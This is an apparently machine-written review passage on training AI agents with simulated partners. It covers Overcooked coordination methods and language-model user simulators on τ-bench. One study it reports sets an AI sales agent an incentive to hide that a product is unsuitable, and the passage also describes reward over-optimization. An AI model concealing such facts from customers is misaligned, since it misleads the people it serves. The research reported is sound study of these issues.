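Varying the kitchen layout is another way to expose an agent to more situations. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025), a single agent practiced with a copy of itself on layouts from a program that can generate about 1.16 × 10¹⁷ of them. The training used no population of partners and no human recordings.

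In games with people, this agent scored higher than agents from population-based training, and participants rated it above the best existing methods. Jha and colleagues suggest that cooperating in many different settings teaches an agent general norms. One such norm might be to step aside for a partner carrying soup, which helps in any kitchen and with any partner. Because the agent trained only with itself, the result is the best evidence from games with people that variety of situations matters.

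Changing the kitchen during training does not necessarily remove arbitrary conventions. Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simple foraging task with two goals, where two agents earn a reward only if they both go to the same goal and stay there. An agent trained with many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with a new partner. When the positions and the partner were both new, it scored about half as much as an agent that had also practiced with varied partners.

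Zhang and colleagues also found that self-play agents trained across many Overcooked kitchens still had different habits. In the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some agents carrying an onion preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise trip, and others preferred to go right.

### What human recordings added

A single clone fitted to many people tends to behave like an average of them. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a model that can produce many different players. The model's encoder compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that describe how the player behaved. Its decoder predicts a player's next action from a set of these numbers, the current situation and the player's earlier moves. A new set of numbers produces a new player, who may fall between two recorded players or combine their habits. The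 method, called GAMMA, trains an agent with a new generated partner in every game.

The recordings can come from programs, people or both. To combine them, Liang and colleagues fitted the model to games between programs, then trained it further on a small set of human games. They sampled practice partners from around the average of the encoder's outputs for the human games. These partners could therefore be human-like without the model learning everything from a few dozen human recordings.

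Eighty people recruited online took part in the test, which compared nine agents in one-minute games. The games used Counter Circuit and a harder version called Multi-strategy Counter, where cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table gives the average scores with people for seven of the agents.

| Practice partners | Human recordings? | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
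|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | No | 26 | 34 |
| GAMMA, fitted to that population | No | 58 | 65 |
| Maximum-entropy population | No | 76 | 64 |
| GAMMA, fitted to that population | No | 81 | 88 |
| One behavior clone | Yes | 54 | 85 |
| GAMMA, fitted to human games only | Yes | 60 | 78 |
| GAMMA, fitted to the maximum-entropy population and human games | Yes | 91 | 93 |

The best estimate of what the human recordings added comes from GAMMA fitted to the maximum-entropy population, where including them raised the score by 10 points (12%) in Counter Circuit and 5 points (5%) in Multi-strategy Counter. The paper doesn't test these differences for significance. In Multi-strategy Counter, the two averages have standard errors of 2.5 and 3.2 points, so the 5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

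The benefit also depends on how researchers use the recordings. In an earlier human study that Liang and colleagues label outdated, GAMMA scored 74 in Multi-strategy Counter without human recordings, 104 when only its decoder was trained further on human games, and 34 when the whole model was. They think the whole model had overfitted to the few human games, and they later fixed the problem by keeping the retrained model closer to the original.

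Human data made more difference when the alternative was training directly with a population. In Multi-strategy Counter, the agent trained with one clone scored 85, a third more than the agent trained with the maximum-entropy population. But an agent trained with GAMMA on the same population scored 88 without any human recordings, so the population was already varied enough and the agent needed a better way to practice with it. Too little variety had been a plausible explanation because people in that layout differ in which soup they make, and a clone may pick up choices that a population never discovers.

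The clone also did much better than Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues had found in 2021. Strouse's agent had practiced with 96 partners for a billion timesteps, while Liang and colleagues used 24 partners and 100 million timesteps. The smaller population is probably not the main reason, since 12 partners had been enough for a good agent in 2021, but the shorter training might be. Whether human data works better than simulated partners can therefore depend on how thoroughly each team trains the agents it compares.

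### How far the proxy could be trusted

Liang and colleagues also tested agents with a human proxy, but mainly agents trained without human data. Those agents did better with both the proxy and real people when trained with GAMMA than when they practiced with the same population directly. With people, the improvements ranged from 5 to 32 points, and five of the six comparisons were significant. Liang and colleagues found that GAMMA's advantage was larger with people than with the proxy.

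The GAMMA paper questions using the proxy to judge an agent trained with a clone, because the proxy is also a clone and the agent can exploit habits that the two share. The paper's results support this concern. With the proxy, the version of GAMMA that used human games ranked no higher than the clone-trained agent. With people in Counter Circuit, it scored 91 and the clone-trained agent scored 54. In the other kitchen, the difference was 8 points and not significant (p = .43).

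The newer study provides some of the best evidence that the 2019 simulation, which also used two clones, made the human-model agent look too good. But the newer study used different agents, so it doesn't provide a correction for the 2019 scores.

### Searching for partners the agent handles badly

GAMMA draws its practice partners at random, so an agent spends much of its time with partners it can already handle. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, added a second program that looks for difficult ones. It chooses the numbers that go into the decoder and tries to maximize

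regret = (partner's score with its own copy) − (partner's score with the agent).

A partner that stands in a corner scores nothing with a copy of itself or with the agent, so its regret is zero. A partner that earns 100 with its copy and 40 with the agent has a regret of 60, so it can cooperate, but the agent hasn't learned to work with it. When Chaudhary and colleagues set the program only to minimize the agent's score, it mostly selected useless partners, including one that stood still in a corner. The search can't alter the decoder, so it can't train a partner to sabotage the game.

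The method, called GOAT, used no human recordings. With the human proxy, it scored significantly higher than four rivals in both Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. Chaudhary and colleagues then tested it with 40 people, who each played one game with each of six agents. In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT kept its lead and scored 38% more than the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, despite its clear lead with the proxy, GOAT was not significantly better than GAMMA or the maximum-entropy agent. Wang and colleagues' proxy had also misranked methods in Counter Circuit.

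Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three agents scored close to the maximum in Counter Circuit. But in the 2024 study, the best version of GAMMA beat the maximum-entropy agent there by 15 points, so at least in that study, scores could still improve.

GOAT also scored significantly higher with people than the agent trained with a clone in both kitchens. So an agent trained without human recordings can do better than the 2019 method if it practices enough with the right simulated partners.

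The p-values in these two studies are probably too small. Chaudhary and colleagues report one of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰ from 40 people, and the smallest in the GAMMA study is about 10⁻¹¹³ from 80. One score per person with each agent could not produce such values, so the tests must have used many more observations and probably treated them as independent. The largest differences are still likely to be real, but the smaller ones are less certain than their p-values suggest.

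### Partners that avoid certain situations

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) produced varied partners by penalizing them for getting close to a particular situation. A partner that would normally carry onions along the top of the kitchen has to find another route if the penalty applies there. The agent spends half its practice games with such partners and half with a copy of itself, and its own reward never includes the penalty. The program gradually stops penalizing situations the task requires, such as picking up a plate.

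Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each of the five original kitchens. State blocking scored highest in every kitchen, both with the human proxy and with people. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for how well the pair worked together.

Even when tests with simulated partners and tests with people agree on the best agent, they may differ on the order of the other agents or the size of the lead. Kang and colleagues counted events in the games with people, and these counts look quite different from the cross-play scores.

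| Training method | Average cross-play score, five kitchens | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 224 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| Maximum-entropy training | 108 | 2.1 |

The delivery counts may include only the agent's own deliveries, since several agents received more items than they passed, so the counts can't fully replace the scores. Still, the two agents with the lowest cross-play scores ranked second and third in deliveries with people. State blocking scored more than twice as high as E3T in cross-play but made only 0.3 more deliveries per game with people.

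E3T is particularly useful for interpreting the 2019 result because its practice partner is close to the control missing from those experiments. The partner is a copy of the agent that makes random moves 30% of the time. With people, E3T made more than twice as many deliveries as self-play, without using human recordings. The random moves may not account for all of this improvement, because E3T also learns to predict its partner's actions.

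The comparison with other methods is less reliable. Kang and colleagues tuned state blocking separately for each kitchen. Their maximum-entropy agent scored only 40 when paired with a copy of itself in Asymmetric Advantages, where plain self-play scored 500, so its training had probably failed there. Their settings also list only the five original kitchens for the cross-environment method, which is built on generating huge numbers of layouts. If it trained only on those five, this was a poor test of the method.

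### Varying the partner and the kitchen together

Jha and colleagues tried to combine varied partners with varied kitchens, but according to Zhang and colleagues, standard models did not perform well. Zhang and colleagues got the combination to work in 2026 by adding a prediction task. Their agent, CECP, trains across generated kitchens with six self-play agents saved at three stages of training. It also has to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, which requires anticipating its partner's next action to some degree.

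Seventy-three people played in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, with one 200-timestep game for each of six methods. CECP scored significantly higher than each of the other five methods, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other methods had trained specifically for the one they were playing in.

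CECP also came first with the human proxy. The proxy average covers all five original kitchens and the human average covers two, so the sizes of CECP's two leads are not directly comparable.

More varied partners can't fully explain CECP's success. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the agents in each population behaved in the same situations. CECP's partners scored 0.30, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play's (0.31) and well below those of another rival, CoMeDi (0.43). CECP differed in its changing kitchens, its prediction task and its extensive practice (3 billion timesteps per agent). Removing the prediction task clearly reduced cross-play scores, but people did not play with that version, so the human study can't show how much each part contributed.

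Natasha Jaques and Yancheng Liang co-wrote the papers on GAMMA, cross-environment training, GOAT and CECP, so the independent comparison by Kang and colleagues is valuable despite its problems. That comparison didn't reproduce GAMMA's advantage over the maximum-entropy agent.

### People who changed jobs

Carroll and colleagues suggested that the human-model agent's lead shrank when it played with people because people learn to work around an inflexible agent. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) provides some evidence on this from a demonstration of software for running such experiments. In Cramped Room, 23 people each played 20 games with the same self-play agent, and 18 pairs of people played 20 games together. These numbers exclude participants who were mostly inactive or left the page.

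People adapted to the agent over the 20 games, gradually making a larger share of the deliveries and leaving more of the onions to it. Their scores with the agent showed no significant change, while human pairs improved steadily.

McDonald and Gonzalez think the agent could do most of the work alone, which hid any improvement in the people. This is consistent with the small kitchen they used, where a person who takes over deliveries frees the agent to fetch onions but may not change the number of soups the pair makes.

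The result counts against the simplest form of the 2019 explanation, in which adaptation always raises the score. It doesn't rule that explanation out for Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, where a stubborn agent lowers the score more. The study didn't include an agent trained with a human model, so it can't show whether people adapt more to self-play agents. Small improvements would also be hard to detect with 23 people.

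Liang and colleagues found that scores rose as people played more rounds, even though their partner kept changing. Those people must have been learning the game, at least in part, and not just the habits of one agent. To measure adaptation to a partner, a study has to separate it from learning the game, for example by introducing a new agent after people have stopped improving with the old one.

### Which explanation the evidence favors

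The best-supported explanation for the 2019 result is a lack of variety in self-play. E3T, GOAT and cross-environment training all did well with people after training without human recordings. Adding human knowledge seems to help, perhaps by 5% to 12% when the simulated partners are already good and by more when they are not. Adaptation by people may partly explain why the lead was smaller in the 2019 human study, but it left the score unchanged in the only direct test.

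It is harder to tell whether agents need varied partners or varied situations, because changing one usually changes the other. A new partner leads the agent into new situations, and even a copy of the agent behaves differently in an unfamiliar kitchen. A human clone supplies both new situations and human habits. The saved starts of Gessler and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of situations alone, but the agents were tested only with other programs.

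The newer human studies also don't compare a self-play agent with one trained with a clone, as the original study did. GAMMA's and GOAT's included a clone-trained agent but no self-play agent, the state-blocking study included a self-play agent but no clone-trained one, and CECP's included neither. A more informative study would have people play with three agents: one trained by ordinary self-play, one trained with a clone, and one trained by self-play starting from moments in recorded human games. The third agent would have practiced in the situations people create, but never with a human-like partner. If it did as well as the clone-trained agent, training with a model of how people act would have added little beyond practice in those situations.

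## Language models as simulated users, 2023–2026

A simulated cook in Overcooked chooses among six actions, but a person asking an AI agent to change a flight can write anything. Researchers now mostly simulate that person with a large language model, which needs only a written description of the role. They call such a program a user simulator. An agent that does well with a user simulator may still do badly with people. Researchers had the same problem earlier with spoken-dialogue systems, which they trained and tested with rule-based and statistical user simulators. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reports that direct comparisons of simulated and real users in conversation were still scarce.

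### A written goal, a conversation and an automatic check

The best-known test of this kind is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 115 customer service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one task, the simulated user plays a customer who wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a colored backlight, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

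The agent never sees these instructions. It has the shop's rules and tools for looking up and changing orders, and must find out the rest by talking to the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state. It also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer was supposed to get. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

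The check is easy to run and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it scores the agent and the simulated customer together. If the customer forgets to mention the condition about the keyboard, the agent can follow every rule and still fail. The agent can also pass without showing that it can ask the right questions, if the customer explains everything in the first message.

Yao and colleagues also proposed a measure of reliability called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt has a pass^4 of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The simulated customer words its messages differently each time, so some of the unreliability may come from the customer. Newer tests use the same arrangement. One is *T1-Bench* (2026), which covers several kinds of service and runs without people.

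### Simulated raters that were too consistent

Researchers had already used language models in a smaller role, as raters that choose the better of two answers. If developers train a language model for too long against a reward model fitted to such choices, its score keeps rising while people like its answers less, because training favors answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. This is called over-optimization, and *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether simulated raters would reproduce it.

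With real raters, the trained models at first won more comparisons against a reference model, then fewer as training continued. With GPT-4 as the only rater, their win rate did not fall. A researcher relying on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that much more training was safe. Yet GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human raters about as often as another person did (65% versus 66% of the time).

What it lacked was inconsistency. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one rating differed from the majority of three others from the same source.

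| Raters | Disagreement with the majority | Harm from over-optimization |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Yes |
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 0.10 | No |
| 13 raters using three models and various prompts | 0.26 | No |
| The same 13, with 25% of choices flipped at random | 0.43 | Yes |

Random flips caused most of the decline. They seemed to cause some even when GPT-4 was the only rater, while 13 different raters without flips caused none. This is probably because a reward model can imitate a consistent rater almost perfectly, which leaves few errors for training to exploit.

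Dubois and colleagues chose 25% because it was the lowest rate they tried that produced the decline. The experiment therefore shows that random noise is enough to cause the harm, but not that disagreements among people are random.

The noisy raters predicted experiments well, ranking training methods and existing models almost exactly as people did. The rank correlation was 0.98, or 0.94 counting only the models that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves. But the noisy raters were bad for training a model for people to use. Human raters preferred the resulting model to the reference 43% of the time, compared with 44% before this training. The figure was 50% after training with the single GPT-4 rater, which was less realistic, and 55% after training with human choices.

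These raters judged single answers to fairly simple instructions. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar failure in whole conversations. Training with a simulated user raised an assistant's reward with that user by 20 points out of 100, but people liked the assistant no better than before.

### Changing only the user

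In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed the model that played the customer. Each customer model went through all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks three times.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
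| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The difference between the two Claude models is about three standard errors. It is the largest of six possible comparisons, but chance alone probably doesn't explain it. A developer who saw an agent improve by 8.9 points would normally credit the agent. Seshadri and colleagues could not tell whether the newer model was a more capable simulated customer or whether its training data had included the tasks.

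In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) repeated the experiment with a newer agent, GPT-5.5, and seven simulated users on 375 tasks. The agent's average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. Jain and Sandhu also checked whether each simulated user had followed its instructions. A language model wrote four to eight criteria for each task, and a conversation passed only if the user met all that applied. This standard is strict enough that a user who independently met each criterion 95% of the time would pass only about 75% of conversations with the average number of criteria, 5.7.

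By this standard, the simulated user broke its instructions in 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded. The most common mistake was giving information before the agent asked for it, as when a phone customer opened with a name and number. This changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, while straying from the goal lowered it by more than 50 points. Among successful conversations, however, early disclosure saved the agent about one tool call, so it made the task easier with little effect on the success rate. In another conversation, the simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did, and the agent still passed.

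Jain and Sandhu measured how well the simulated user followed its script, not how realistic it was. A real customer might well open with a name and number. The grading also missed some mistakes. In 54 phone-support conversations, the simulated user skipped a required action, but 23 of these conversations still met every criterion.

### People with the same instructions

Seshadri and colleagues next gave the customer's instructions to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who chatted with the same GPT-4o agent. The agent succeeded on 45.2% of tasks with US participants.

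That figure isn't comparable with the 67.0% to 75.9% in the table, because people did only 18 of the 115 tasks, chosen to balance difficulty. The researchers had measured difficulty by running every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, which gave success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. They took three tasks from each level, so the simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was 50%. The comparable figures are therefore 45.2% with people and 50% in simulation, a gap of less than 5 points.

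A small gap in the average can hide large gaps that cancel out. The researchers therefore calculated a calibration error,

calibration error = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts made at that level. The absolute value stops an overestimate at one level from canceling an underestimate at another. For US participants, the error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had never solved with the simulated customer, and in only 39.0% at the 60% level.

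| Participants | Ages | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18 and over | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18 and over | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two US dialect groups remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest, at about 19 points, among people aged 55 and over, but that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were not significant.

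On average, the simulated customer predicted success almost exactly for speakers of Standard American English but overestimated it by more than 10 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The study can't show that dialect itself caused this difference, because one group was White and the other Black. The two groups' messages were about equally long and polite, so length and politeness don't explain it.

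### What five noisy runs can explain

Both dialect groups worked on the same 18 tasks, so the comparison between them doesn't depend much on how the researchers measured difficulty. The calibration errors do depend on that measure, which is noisy because it comes from only five runs. If the simulated pair solves a task 20% of the time, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs, which would put the task at the 0% level. If the researchers had repeated the five runs with the same simulated customer, success would probably have gone up at the 0% level and down at the 100% level, and both changes would count as errors in the formula.

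As a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the true success rates of tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A task with k successes in five runs then has an expected true rate of (k + 1)/7, which is 14% for tasks at the 0% level, 57% at the 60% level and 86% at the 100% level. Even with unlimited human data, a simulated customer that matched people perfectly would still have a calibration error of about 8.6 points, nearly three-quarters of the 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The error would be smaller if most tasks had true success rates near 0% or 100%.

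Noise of this kind probably doesn't explain the whole error. It would produce 57% success at the 60% level, where the agent succeeded 39% of the time with people, and 14% at the 0% level, where it succeeded 31% of the time. But each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of either gap.

It may fully explain another result. Simulated customers used polite words such as "please" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people. When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite and repeated the five runs, 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level. They concluded that the prompt affects measured difficulty. Under the assumption above, repeating the runs with the original prompt would also change the level of about 11 tasks.

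### How 31 simulated users compared with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups covered every task, so the researchers could compare people with other people as well as with 31 simulated users. They also defined difficulty by averaging over all the simulated users, which is much less noisy than using five runs with a single simulated user.

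They combined six scores, each out of 100, into an index. Four describe behavior: communication style, how the user gives information, how the user seeks or expresses clarity, and reactions when something goes wrong. For each habit, such as the share of messages that are polite, the score is

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulated user's rate and H is the human rate. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. The fifth part of the index is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points. The sixth measures how closely the simulated user's answers to a survey about the agent match people's answers.

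| User | Index | Communication style | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 92.7 | 87.4 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 45.1 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 51.6 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 31.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 44.1 | 10.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 26.4 | 8.1 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored much lower, but its calibration error was as low as the error between groups of people, which was 8.1. A simulated user can therefore write quite unlike a customer and still give the agent about the right success rate at each level of difficulty. Zero is not a realistic target for calibration error, since even groups of people differ from each other. Seshadri and colleagues had no such baseline from real people.

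People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. One person returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered the same request in full, friendly sentences and finished in three turns. It also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. When something went wrong, it tended to suggest an alternative politely, where a person might complain.

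The index gives rare habits as much weight as common ones. If people ask for clarification in 0.8% of messages and a simulated user never does, the score for that habit is zero, although the difference would hardly affect an agent. The index also mostly compares averages, so a simulated user with average habits can score well without reflecting how much people vary. Cloned players had the same problem when they were used to test agents in Overcooked. The researchers counted habits by matching words, and counted signs of frustration in all messages, including those that did not follow a mistake by the agent.

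### Why the agent succeeded less often with people

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose language models as simulated users, in up to 77.8% of tasks. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which users supply complete information and cooperate even when the agent makes mistakes. The agent succeeded less often with four models fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' trouble following the instructions.

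The easy-mode explanation is plausible, but the people in these studies were also playing assigned roles. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and judged the user to be at fault in 62.2% and 40.0% of them, respectively. A person playing a customer may misread the script and ask for the wrong product. Real customers may be vague or impatient, but they are less likely to be mistaken about what they want. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to screen out people who played the role badly, which should have removed some of these mistakes. They acknowledge that role-play differs from having a real need.

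The automatic check for success also often disagreed with the people who took part in the conversations. Participants rated 70.6% of the conversations it failed as successful, and 33% of the conversations it passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Replacing the simulated user with a person would not fix this, because the same program would still score the conversations.

Neither study used real people to compare several agents, so neither shows whether simulated users rank agents incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then checking the ranking by having people do a smaller set of tasks.

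### Stronger models and better prompts

More capable models were not reliably better simulated users. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower on the index than the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Opus 4 scored slightly lower than Claude 3 Haiku. The index rose reliably with general ability only among OpenAI's GPT models. Suh and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more fluently without writing more like the people they represent. This makes sense because developers train assistants to be clearer, more complete and more courteous than customers often are.

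Telling the model how people behave did not solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the share containing dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might work.

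### Simulations that pointed to different causes

Researchers also use simulated people to find out what makes an interaction go well. A simulation could get the success rate wrong and still identify the right causes. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, tested this with 2,000 simulated conversations and 290 people. In some conversations, a job candidate negotiated salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. In others, the AI had a reason to hide something, such as the fact that a product was unsuitable. The researchers varied AI traits such as warmth, expertise and transparency (showing the user some of its private reasoning).

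In the hiring simulations, the candidate's personality mattered most; agreeable candidates, for example, earned fewer points. With real candidates, the AI's traits mattered most, especially transparency. In the sales conversations, the results with people were almost the complete reverse of those in the simulations. Transparency lowered ratings of the AI's truthfulness and of what the customer learned and gained when the customers were simulated, but raised them when the customers were real. A language model gave those ratings in both cases, but the people themselves rated a transparent AI as less truthful, perhaps because they could see its motives.

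Some of the disagreement about personality comes from the study design. The researchers made half the simulated users agreeable and half disagreeable, but only 25 of the 290 real people were low in agreeableness. A trait with two values and a fixed effect explains variation in proportion to q(1 − q), where q is the share of people who have the trait. This is 0.25 for an even split and 0.08 for 25 in 290, so the same effect would explain about a third as much variation among the real people. They were split more evenly on extraversion, with 118 high and 172 low, but its effects were still weaker than those of the AI's traits. The model may also have exaggerated the simulated users' personalities because it received them as instructions.

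The analysis ranks causes by strength but doesn't test them for statistical significance, and Cohen and colleagues used only GPT-4o for the simulations. The reversal in the sales conversations is harder to attribute to personality, because the researchers set the AI's transparency the same way for people and simulated users.

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared individual shoppers with simulated twins. Forty people shopped with Amazon's assistant Rufus, and the researchers then built a twin of each person from their background and had it repeat the tasks. The twins matched people well on whether to buy anything, with an F1 score of 0.9 (a combined measure of missed and false predictions, where 1 is perfect). That score is less impressive than it looks, because a twin that always bought something would reach 0.9 if 82% of people did. Only about 2% of the pairs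 chose the same product. The twins' feedback on the assistant's design resembled people's, so they may be more useful for finding faults in a shopping assistant than for predicting what someone will buy.

### Training with simulated users, then testing with people

Suh and colleagues tested simulated users as training partners. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. Other language models judged the conversations and set the reward. One simulated user was an ordinary model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real users had written to chatbots.

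They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person worked with two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time.

| Practice partner | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | How often people preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
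| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Only training with the fine-tuned user produced an assistant that people clearly preferred to the original. They also preferred it to the role-play-trained assistant 57.3% of the time. The improvements were modest, but their 95% confidence intervals excluded 50%.

The role-playing user was also poor for testing, because the two trained assistants scored almost the same with it. The fine-tuned user ranked them correctly, but even with it, the assistant trained with the role-playing user scored 12 points higher than the original, an improvement that people did not notice. The language models that did the scoring may be partly responsible for this mismatch. The scores also covered many kinds of conversation, while people did only writing tasks.

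People tested only the simplest kind of role-playing user. On a benchmark built from recorded human conversations, assistants trained with that kind beat the original assistant 55.4% of the time. The rate rose to 59.9% when the role-playing user began with a real person's first message and 61.3% when it was given a personality, compared with 68.4% for the fine-tuned user. Fine-tuning a larger model as the user improved the assistant further, but using a larger role-playing model made no significant difference. It is unknown whether people would notice these improvements.

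The success of fine-tuning is surprising because UserLM-8B, a simulated user made by a similar method, scored only 62.0 on the index in Zhou and colleagues' results. However, a simulated τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions, which UserLM-8B did badly, while a partner for practicing open conversation mainly has to write the sort of thing people write. UserLM-8B was also smaller than the 14-billion-parameter model that Suh and colleagues used.

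Agents trained with role-playing simulated users have worked with real people in other settings. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes UserRL, a collection of training tasks with simulated users that includes travel planning, persuasion and working out what a user wants. A mid-sized open model trained on these tasks did better than proprietary models, and tests with real people confirmed the result. Training may have worked there because of the kind of task. Suh and colleagues found no significant difference between their two trained assistants in math or coding, where a correct answer matters more than how the user behaves. The largest differences were in creative writing and role-play.

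*MIMESIS* (2026) combines several of these ideas in a nine-billion-parameter simulated user, trained first on human conversations and then, through reinforcement learning, to show 13 realistic habits. In eight environments, agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine unfamiliar simulated users. Testing with unfamiliar users guards against an agent that has learned the quirks of one partner but, as with the two clones in Overcooked, not against quirks that the simulated users share.
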